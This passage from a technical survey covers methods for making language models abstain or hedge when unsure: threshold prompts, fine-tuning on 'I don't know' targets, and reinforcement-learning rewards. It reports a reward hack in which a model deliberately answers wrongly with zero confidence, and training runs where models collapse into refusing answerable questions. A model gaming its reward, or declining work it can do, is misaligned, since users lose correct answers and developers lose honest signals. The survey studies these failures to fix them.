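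Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

Without the line, models declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one checkpoint. This is inconsistent with any threshold rule unless the model's confidence in its answer changed.

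### When the prompt supplies the probability

The models might have been trying to apply the rule but unable to estimate their own chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed a model its own answer to one of 50 questions in each prompt, stated the probability that the answer was correct, repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

At a stated probability of 70%, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%. At a stated probability of 40% it abstains at both thresholds, and at 95% it answers at both. Moon measured how far the tendency to answer fell between the two thresholds in cases where the model should switch, then subtracted the change in cases where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one whose answers don't depend on the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

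So supplying the missing estimate did not make the models follow the threshold, which supports, but doesn't prove, the view that they were responding to wording. The Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. When Moon posed the same choice in the abstract, with no actual question or answer, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Some of these models can compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but they hardly do so when given a real answer.

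### Size or reasoning

Kalai and colleagues' models did respond to the threshold, and they are presumably much larger than Moon's. The difference in questions is unlikely to explain the different results, because none of the four finished models in Moon's main set abstained detectably more at the 90% threshold than at 75% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection from the same test.

Moon's results for larger models give the size explanation some support. In three families, the larger version responded more to supplied probabilities, and two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on that test. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. In two 32-billion-parameter models, abstention changed by about one point. Up to that size, being better at the comparison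 did not lead to better decisions about when to abstain.

Reasoning may matter as much as size. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested could reason before they answered, whereas most of Moon's replied directly. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

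GPT-5-mini's results point the same way. With default settings, it abstained on most of SimpleQA. Zong and colleagues ran it on SimpleQA Verified at minimal reasoning effort, and it answered every question when the prompt didn't give it permission to abstain. Their prompt also required every reply to begin with "Answer:", which may have discouraged abstention, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

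At that setting, the size of the penalty for an error also had little effect on GPT-5-mini. In one version of the prompt, right answers earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. The share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. They also tried a reward of 40 points for "I don't know", which should have stopped the model from answering any questions. The published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of them.

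A direct test would run one large model at every threshold, with reasoning on and off and the same wording throughout.

### Combining the instructions

In their full prompt, Zong and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 70%. They also ask for a probability and list five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

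The table gives the results on PopQA. The AUROC figures treat abstention as the cue and follow from the published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Permission only | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | Full prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission only | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Full prompt | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.69 |
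| Llama 3 8B | Permission only | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | Full prompt | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.75 |

With the full prompt, all three models got better at choosing which questions to decline, and Llama stopped declining almost every question. But under the prompt's own scoring, all three did worse than a model that always said "I don't know", which would score 0.40 points per question. Gemini scored about 0.37, GPT-5-mini 0.34 and Llama 0.21. They answered too often under this scoring, as the larger models did at Kalai and colleagues' higher penalties.

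Removing the points from GPT-5-mini's prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and selective risk from 36% to 43%. Removing the request for a probability instead lowered coverage to 25% and AUROC to 0.65. Asking for a probability therefore seems to keep a model from abstaining too often, but the probability it gives can still be poor. Among the answers Llama gave under the full prompt, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points.

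Zong and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked only for an answer and a probability and allowed the model to abstain. A program then kept the most confident answers until coverage matched that of the full prompt. The AUROC was 0.74 for GPT-5-mini, slightly better than with the full prompt, but only 0.66 for Gemini and 0.64 for Llama. They report that the full prompt improved abstention quality by 28.7% over this method. That figure averages an 8% loss for GPT-5-mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, so it is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from another model.

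### Leaving the threshold to a program

A prompt can easily change how often a model abstains, and it can sometimes improve which questions the model declines. It is much less reliable for setting an exact level of caution. When that level matters, a developer can ask the model for its confidence and have a program apply a threshold.

Moon tried this by asking each of the 12 checkpoints whether its own answer was true and reading the probability it gave to "True". Moon then corrected these probabilities using questions with known answers. With the corrected probabilities, the program answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. With the "I abstain" line, the same checkpoints had answered only 7% to 9% at every threshold. They had not used the information in these probabilities, which was enough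 to answer many more questions at the lowest threshold.

The correction has to be fitted on questions similar to the ones it will be used on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the program answered too many questions at the 75% threshold and scored below a model that always abstains. The amount of data also matters. For one model, a correction based on 200 questions gave a positive score at that threshold, but one based on 100 did not.

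### Checking for a change of tone

A developer should run the same questions with and without the new instruction. If the model abstains more with it, the developer can require a best guess after each abstention and grade the guesses. Suppose 70% of the answers the model gives are right. If 70% of its guesses are also right, the instruction has only made it answer less often. If only 20% are right, the model is abstaining on questions it would probably get wrong.

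For hedges, the developer can compare AUROC before and after adding the instruction. Suppose a model used to hedge 10% of its answers and now hedges 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. It sounds far more modest, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The developer should also check whether the answers themselves have changed, because an instruction about doubt can change their content as well as their wording.

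A stated threshold needs two further tests. In the first, the developer changes the number and keeps the wording. The model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and none that it declined at a lower threshold. In the second, the developer changes the wording and keeps the number, and the model should answer about the same share of questions. Moon's checkpoints abstained on 35% of the questions under one paraphrase of the 75% rule and on 10% under another. Under the original wording, also asking for a reply of a few words cut abstention from 20% to 9%.

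## Fine-tuning on examples of hedging and "I don't know"

A prompt doesn't change the model itself, so its effect lasts only while the instruction is present. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a few thousand questions with suitable replies, after which the model can express doubt even without an instruction to do so. A program can write those replies, but it first has to test which questions the model can answer correctly.

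### Making the examples

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set out a typical procedure:

1. Ask the original model each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Count how many of the ten replies contain the correct answer.
3. If the count reaches a chosen cut-off, use one of the model's own correct replies as the target. Otherwise, use "I don't know".
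4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their target replies.

A developer can also use two cut-offs and write a hedged answer for the questions in between, such as "I think it was 1874, but I'm not sure". For three questions that the model gets right 9, 5 and 0 times in ten, the targets would be:

| Right in ten tries | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 9 | Cut-off 10 | Two cut-offs, 9 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
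| 9 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" | Answer |
| 5 | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Hedged answer |
| 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

One way to choose the cut-off is the L/(1 + L) rule, by which 5 suits a one-point penalty for a wrong answer and 9 suits a nine-point penalty. Cheng and colleagues mostly used 10, so they labelled a question "I don't know" if the model got it wrong even once in ten tries. They found that the more questions they labelled this way, the more often the trained model declined to answer.

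Ten tries give only a rough estimate of how reliably a model answers a question. If it has a 90% chance of getting the question right, it will get ten out of ten only about 35% of the time. With a cut-off of 10, two questions that the model answers equally reliably can easily get opposite labels. Asking more times or leaving out borderline questions would help.

### From percentages to a new token

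Before ChatGPT's release, Lin, Hilton and Evans had already fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022). They used about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer, right or wrong, and GPT-3's percentage accuracy on questions of that type.

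They scored the result by averaging (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and 90% confidence in a wrong answer scores 0.81. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated percentages scored 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its answers and 0.341 for giving the same confidence every time. But on multiplication and division, the stated percentages (0.155) did no better than giving the same confidence every time (0.153) and worse than GPT-3's assigned probabilities (0.104).

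In another version, GPT-3 used one of five words to express its confidence. Lin and colleagues tried a scale from "lowest" to "highest", but the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better. So the model can learn to associate almost any word with a level of accuracy, and the word's ordinary meaning helps little. Fifty examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the relevant information.

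Labelling by type of question is crude. It could teach GPT-3 to doubt that 10 × 10 = 100, because the model gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Later researchers have usually labelled each question separately. In *R-Tuning* (2023), for example, Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked the model each question once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

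The scores here are average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but also rises with accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, LLaMA 13B scored 68.9 with this method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects outside the training data, the gain was 10 points. Other gains were often under one point, and in one test of the 7B model the method did worse, scoring 74.6 against 78.1.

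Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models on data in which stock phrases such as "It is not known" replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, LLaMA 13B then answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. The same model, fine-tuned on all the correct answers, attempted every question and got 66.5% right. Training on the stock phrases therefore led to about 28 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

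Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did without questions and answers altogether. They added a new token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and continued its next-word training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top choice for the next word was wrong, part of the training target moved from the correct word to the new token:

share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of correct word / probability of top choice)

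Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and for the last word the model gives "Germany" a probability of 60% and "France" 15%. Training then moves ½ × (1 − 0.15/0.60) = 0.375 of the target from "France" to the new token, leaving 62.5% on "France". If "France" is already the model's top choice, nothing moves, and the training penalises any probability the model gives to the token. Without that penalty and the factor of ½, the model learned to predict the token almost everywhere.

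The table shows Mistral 7B's results per 100 questions, which the researchers rephrased as sentences to complete. I calculated the number of wrong answers from the published rates. The last row in each group shows a method that needs no training. It samples several answers and abstains unless more than half of them agree in meaning.

| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
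| TriviaQA | Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | New token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| TriviaQA | Repeated sampling | 52.5 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
| PopQA | Original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| PopQA | New token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |
| PopQA | Repeated sampling | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |

The new token was only somewhat better than repeated sampling, but it requires one answer instead of several. However, it required training on a billion tokens of text and failed on the two smallest models.

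Many words could follow "She walked into the", so a wrong guess at the next word doesn't always show ignorance. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting the method to words that carry facts, such as names. In HPI's *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview with two of the researchers, Dobler points out that creative writing has no defined right answer, so a commercial chatbot would have to handle many situations that these tests leave out.

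### Why the examples must fit the model

Fine-tuning examples made for one model can harm another, because questions familiar to the first may be unfamiliar to the second. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when a model is given an unfamiliar question, its invented answers tend to resemble the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned to answer such questions with confident dates learns to produce confident dates, while one fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" learns to give that reply.

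Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of both dangers in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers, whether or not the model could already answer them. On new TriviaQA questions, its share of right answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%.

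They also fine-tuned it with "I don't know" as the target for questions it had missed, and compared this with merely permitting it to say so in the prompt. The utility columns apply the earlier formula to their results:

| Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA | Right | Wrong | Utility, L = 1 | Utility, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| Permission in the prompt | 53.9% | 20.8% | 0.33 | −0.09 |
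| Standard fine-tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 43.5% | 10.9% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Standard fine-tuning removed 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 21 right ones. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it gained nothing, but with a three-point penalty it was clearly better than the prompt. The model may have declined to answer too often partly because four out of five training examples had "I don't know" as the target.

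Zhu and colleagues blame two other causes. One is that very similar questions often get opposite labels, which makes it hard for the model to learn what separates them. The other is that the labels become outdated during training. They record which questions the original model could answer, but fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling facts it previously recalled unreliably, and the examples still train it to decline those questions.

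The ParaRel results fit this explanation. The original LLaMA 13B got 41.5% of the questions right, and the version trained with stock phrases answered 44%. But ordinary fine-tuning raised the same model's accuracy to 66.5%, so the stock-phrase version could probably have learned to answer many of the questions it learned to decline.

Zhu and colleagues looked for stale labels by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model on questions it already answered well, then testing it again. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%. That figure overstates the problem, because it includes even tiny rises. On TriviaQA, where they counted right answers in ten tries, 12% to 23% of the questions that started below 50% improved, depending on how many examples they used.

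Their method drops the questions on which the model improves. From the rest, it keeps the right answers the model was most certain of and the wrong ones it was least certain of. They present this as a cure for over-abstention, but in the table it produces slightly fewer right answers than standard fine-tuning, and its advantage comes from making fewer mistakes. The method also tends to leave out the model's confident errors, which listeners most need to be warned about.

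### Tracing abstention to individual examples

Most fine-tuning sets contain few examples written to teach abstention, so a developer may want to know which other examples affect it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied this in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with 64,000 examples from the set used to train Tülu-style assistants. They used influence functions to estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a model's tendency to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

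For each model, the researchers picked the 1,600 examples that seemed to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 that seemed to discourage it most. One of the discouraging examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply compared them at length. The researchers then retrained the model from the same starting point after deleting one of the groups, doubling its weight, or keeping its questions but replacing each reply with one of 80 ways of declining to answer.

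Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better, although it changed only 2.5% of the examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the discouraging examples raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 47% to 63%, compared with 50% for rewriting random ones. Replacing the replies with cheerful agreement to help reduced abstention. This suggests that developers gain more from correcting overconfident replies than from removing them.

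The model abstained more, but its judgement improved little. The 7-billion-parameter version still answered or declined correctly on 70% of all questions. The published averages imply that it now declined roughly 25% of the answerable questions, up from about 11%. With abstention treated as the cue, AUROC rose only from about 0.68 to 0.69. Luo and colleagues also rewrote the replies without checking what the model knew, so the training could teach it to recognise certain kinds of question but could teach it little about the gaps in its own knowledge.

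### Hedges learned as politeness

A model can also learn hedges that don't express doubt. In *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) wanted a virtual tutor that hedges to spare a student's feelings. Their data came from 24 American teenagers who taught one another algebra for 60 hours. A typical hedge in such lessons is "I think you could add four to both sides". Earlier research on peer tutoring found that confident tutors hedged more when they and their students got on less well.

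The researchers fine-tuned three small language models on these conversations and checked whether the models hedged where the real tutors had. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the tutors' hedges that a model matched with the share of its own hedges that were in the right place. A perfect score is 1, and the best model reached 0.54. They then had each model write 50 candidate replies and used a separate program to select one that matched the real tutor's choice to hedge or not. This raised the best score to 0.85.

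The higher score shows that the models could produce hedges on demand, since the selection step used information about whether the tutor had hedged. Abulimiti and colleagues acknowledge that the models could not necessarily produce hedges where they were most needed. Even if a model had imitated these tutors perfectly, its hedges would not have been a useful warning of mistakes, because it would soften correct algebra for a nervous student and might state wrong algebra flatly to a friend.

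### Signs that the training has failed

It is a bad sign when a model uses the same stock phrase in every doubtful reply. Fine-tuning can easily produce this by accident, since Cheng and colleagues used a single sentence for every unknown question. Even when the phrase is used in the right places, readers can't tell from it how close the model came to an answer. Varying the wording is not enough to fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues used 16 phrases, including "It is impossible to know", which their model gave when asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although the answer is Paris.

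Another sign is doubt about easy questions. A developer can set aside new questions that the original model got right ten times out of ten and count how many the trained model hedges on or declines. Some doubt is inevitable, but if the rate is about the same as on questions the original model always missed, the model has only learned to sound unsure. The developer can also train a second copy on the same replies, with the "I don't know" targets shuffled among the questions. If training on the real labels doesn't produce a higher AUROC than training on the shuffled ones, the model has learned nothing about its errors from them.

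Accuracy can also suffer, and abstentions may hide the loss. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from their trained Mistral model and found that the original model had answered 9% of those questions correctly. A developer can detect this loss by requiring a best guess after every "I don't know" and comparing total accuracy before and after training. Developers also need to test unrelated skills. Rewriting training examples lowered the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' smallest model on school mathematics from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples lowered it as much.

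The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares models trained to decline both harmful requests and questions they can't answer. When training on harmful requests came first, general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially, while the reverse order preserved them. Finished assistants have usually had safety training, so a developer who adds "I don't know" examples to one is typically following the riskier order.

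## Rewarding a model for admitting doubt

Fine-tuning needs a target reply for every question, and the targets go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The model writes new replies at every step, so the scores reflect what it can do at that point.

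Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO or a variant of it. GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives one right answer and three wrong ones, and only right answers earn a point. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If one of the three wrong answers had been "I don't know" instead, it would also have got −0.58, and training would have made it less likely too.

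### Points for right answers, errors and abstentions

The simplest remedy is to score an abstention above an error. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. By the L/(1 + L) rule, a model scores best under this reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. They trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on new CRAG questions when the prompt included passages from a search.

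| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward (abstaining scores −1, like an error) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the two-way reward, and about four fewer right ones. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model answered nearly all of them wrongly. Without the search passages, the three-way reward cut errors from 44.5% to 16.3%, and right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

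Wei and colleagues also varied the points for abstaining. Awarding −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points puts the break-even chance of being right at 25%, 50% or 75%. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions respectively, so it became more cautious as the break-even point rose, as it should.

In another version, the model earned a point for abstaining on any question that the original model had missed in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered the average score. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's abilities changed during training. Labels can become outdated in the same way during fine-tuning.

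In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) describe Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. They trained a separate model for each value of λ. They began with logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which. With no penalty for errors, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a one-point penalty, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

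They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult school mathematics problems. The utility columns apply the earlier formula to their results.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Utility, L = 1 | Utility, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The one-point penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by one per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 points removed another 3.5 errors per 100 problems, but also about 25 right answers. That trade is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

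When a model abstains, the question can also go to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained. This chain of five models got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But the last model had been trained with no penalty and answered almost everything, so errors rose to 10.0%, close to where they started.

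### Points for an honest percentage

An abstention doesn't show whether the model's best answer had a 45% chance of being right or a 5% chance. A stated probability does, but the reward must not favour exaggeration. The squared-error penalty by which Lin and colleagues judged GPT-3, known as the Brier score, meets that condition. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the average penalty is:

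p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term on the right by stating a different probability, and the second is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
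| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a model whose accuracy fell from 31% to under 1% with this reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

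reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its average reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate error earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance accurately.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. In two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both passages, so that the model would often have to answer without enough evidence. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

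| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for right answers only, the model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy, and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, though, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is also modest. The token probabilities of the model trained only for right answers ranked its HotpotQA answers slightly better, at 0.72, but scored only 0.60 on the other datasets.

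The RLCR prompt asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a percentage, but most of the benefit came from the reward. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding it to the model trained for right answers lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned a model on examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

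RLCR expresses confidence as a percentage, but most chatbot users read sentences. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to give a confidence score for each sentence, and a second model then rewrites the scores as hedges. The main reward depends on how closely the score matches the model's consistency when it answers the same question repeatedly. The model also predicts how close that match will be, and training reinforces its better replies more strongly when the prediction is accurate.

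Qwen3-8B's average score across ten datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. With the same training but no prediction step, it was only 0.51. After the rewriting, the match between the hedges and the model's consistency was still 0.83. But this measure compares the wording only with the model's consistency, so it doesn't penalize errors that the model repeats every time.

### How the penalty can drop out

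Three-way rewards have a weakness that the basic arithmetic hides. A developer may want one model that becomes more cautious when the prompt states a higher confidence threshold. One way to score it, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, where t is the threshold. Suppose the model gives four replies, all of them answers, and the advantage is simply the reward minus the group average:

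| Reply | Reward, t = 0.5 | Advantage | Reward, t = 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0.1 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.9 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.9 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.9 | −0.25 |

Raising the threshold lowers every reward and the average by 0.4, so the advantages stay the same. From this group, the model learns to prefer the right answer but not when to abstain. If "I don't know" replaces one of the wrong answers, its advantage is +0.125 at the lower threshold and +0.425 at the higher one, so the threshold again affects what the model learns. Many models start out answering almost everything, so groups that include an abstention can be rare early in training.

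Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, creates a similar problem even when the group contains an abstention. If a group has three wrong answers and one "I don't know", a one-point penalty gives rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0. A nine-point penalty gives −9, −9, −9 and 0, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large. After normalization, the abstention gets +1.73 and each error gets −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

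*EchoSpec* (2026) proves this for groups of any size and shows how far it can distort training. With a penalty of 0.1 points, a model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below about 9%, but under standard GRPO, the models were abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.

He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that most groups in their training contained only one or two different rewards. This would explain why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds had failed. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, since a 99% threshold calls for a penalty of 99 points. So during training they also gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds by a common factor, which leaves the break-even point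 unchanged.

The resulting model, built on Qwen3-4B, abstained more often when the prompt set a higher accuracy target. Across eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of the questions at a target of 10% and about 49% at a target of 90%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The earlier method's results hardly changed with the target. The new model still fell short of the 90% target on average, so users cannot yet count on getting the accuracy they ask for.

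*TIAR* (2026) objects that TruthRL treats easy and hard questions alike. It proposes that abstaining should earn up to 1 point when every attempt at an answer is wrong and lose up to 1 point when every attempt is right. This strengthens the training signal on very easy and very hard questions, but answering and abstaining still break even at a 50% chance of being right, so it wouldn't help a developer who wants a stricter model.

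### Collapse into always abstaining

Some models learn to abstain on everything. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and it earns one point for each right answer and loses three for each error. Answering every question earns 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points on average, whereas always abstaining earns zero. Early training can therefore make abstention more likely on all questions before the model has learned which ones it can answer. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Training then has no right answer to reinforce, even if the model could solve the problem.

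In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the model with a 20-point penalty collapsed in this way. With a 10-point penalty, abstention on the easier puzzles reached 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. These runs used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so removing that division doesn't prevent collapse.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed the process mathematically in a simplified model and showed that the average reward climbs towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer watching only the reward would therefore see steady improvement. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but near total abstention its effect weakens along with the reward signal. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training made the model stop answering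 questions that it could still solve within ten steps. Developers should therefore track coverage as well as reward, and check during training whether the model can still answer the questions it declines.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed what training maximises. Their ordinary reward gives 1 point for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. In place of the average reward, their method, GracefulRL, maximises:

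(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%. Training therefore still strongly rewards the occasional right answer from a model that almost always abstains. In practice, the method divides the credit for success among the right answers in a group, so a lone right answer gets four times as much as each of four would. A group of only abstentions still leaves nothing to reinforce, which may be why results on a maze task improved when the researchers sampled more attempts.

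The maze task also showed that small changes to the ordinary reward can greatly change how a network behaves. A small network could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. Trained with a standard method, it always retreated when the safe square was worth 0.3 points or more. At 0.2 points it still had some successes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it almost stopped retreating.

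When Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with 0.4 points for abstaining, the standard method produced a model that abstained on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the model got 21% of problems right, abstained on 58% and got the other 21% wrong. Under the ordinary reward, that scores 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.44 points per problem, only slightly more than the 0.40 for always abstaining.

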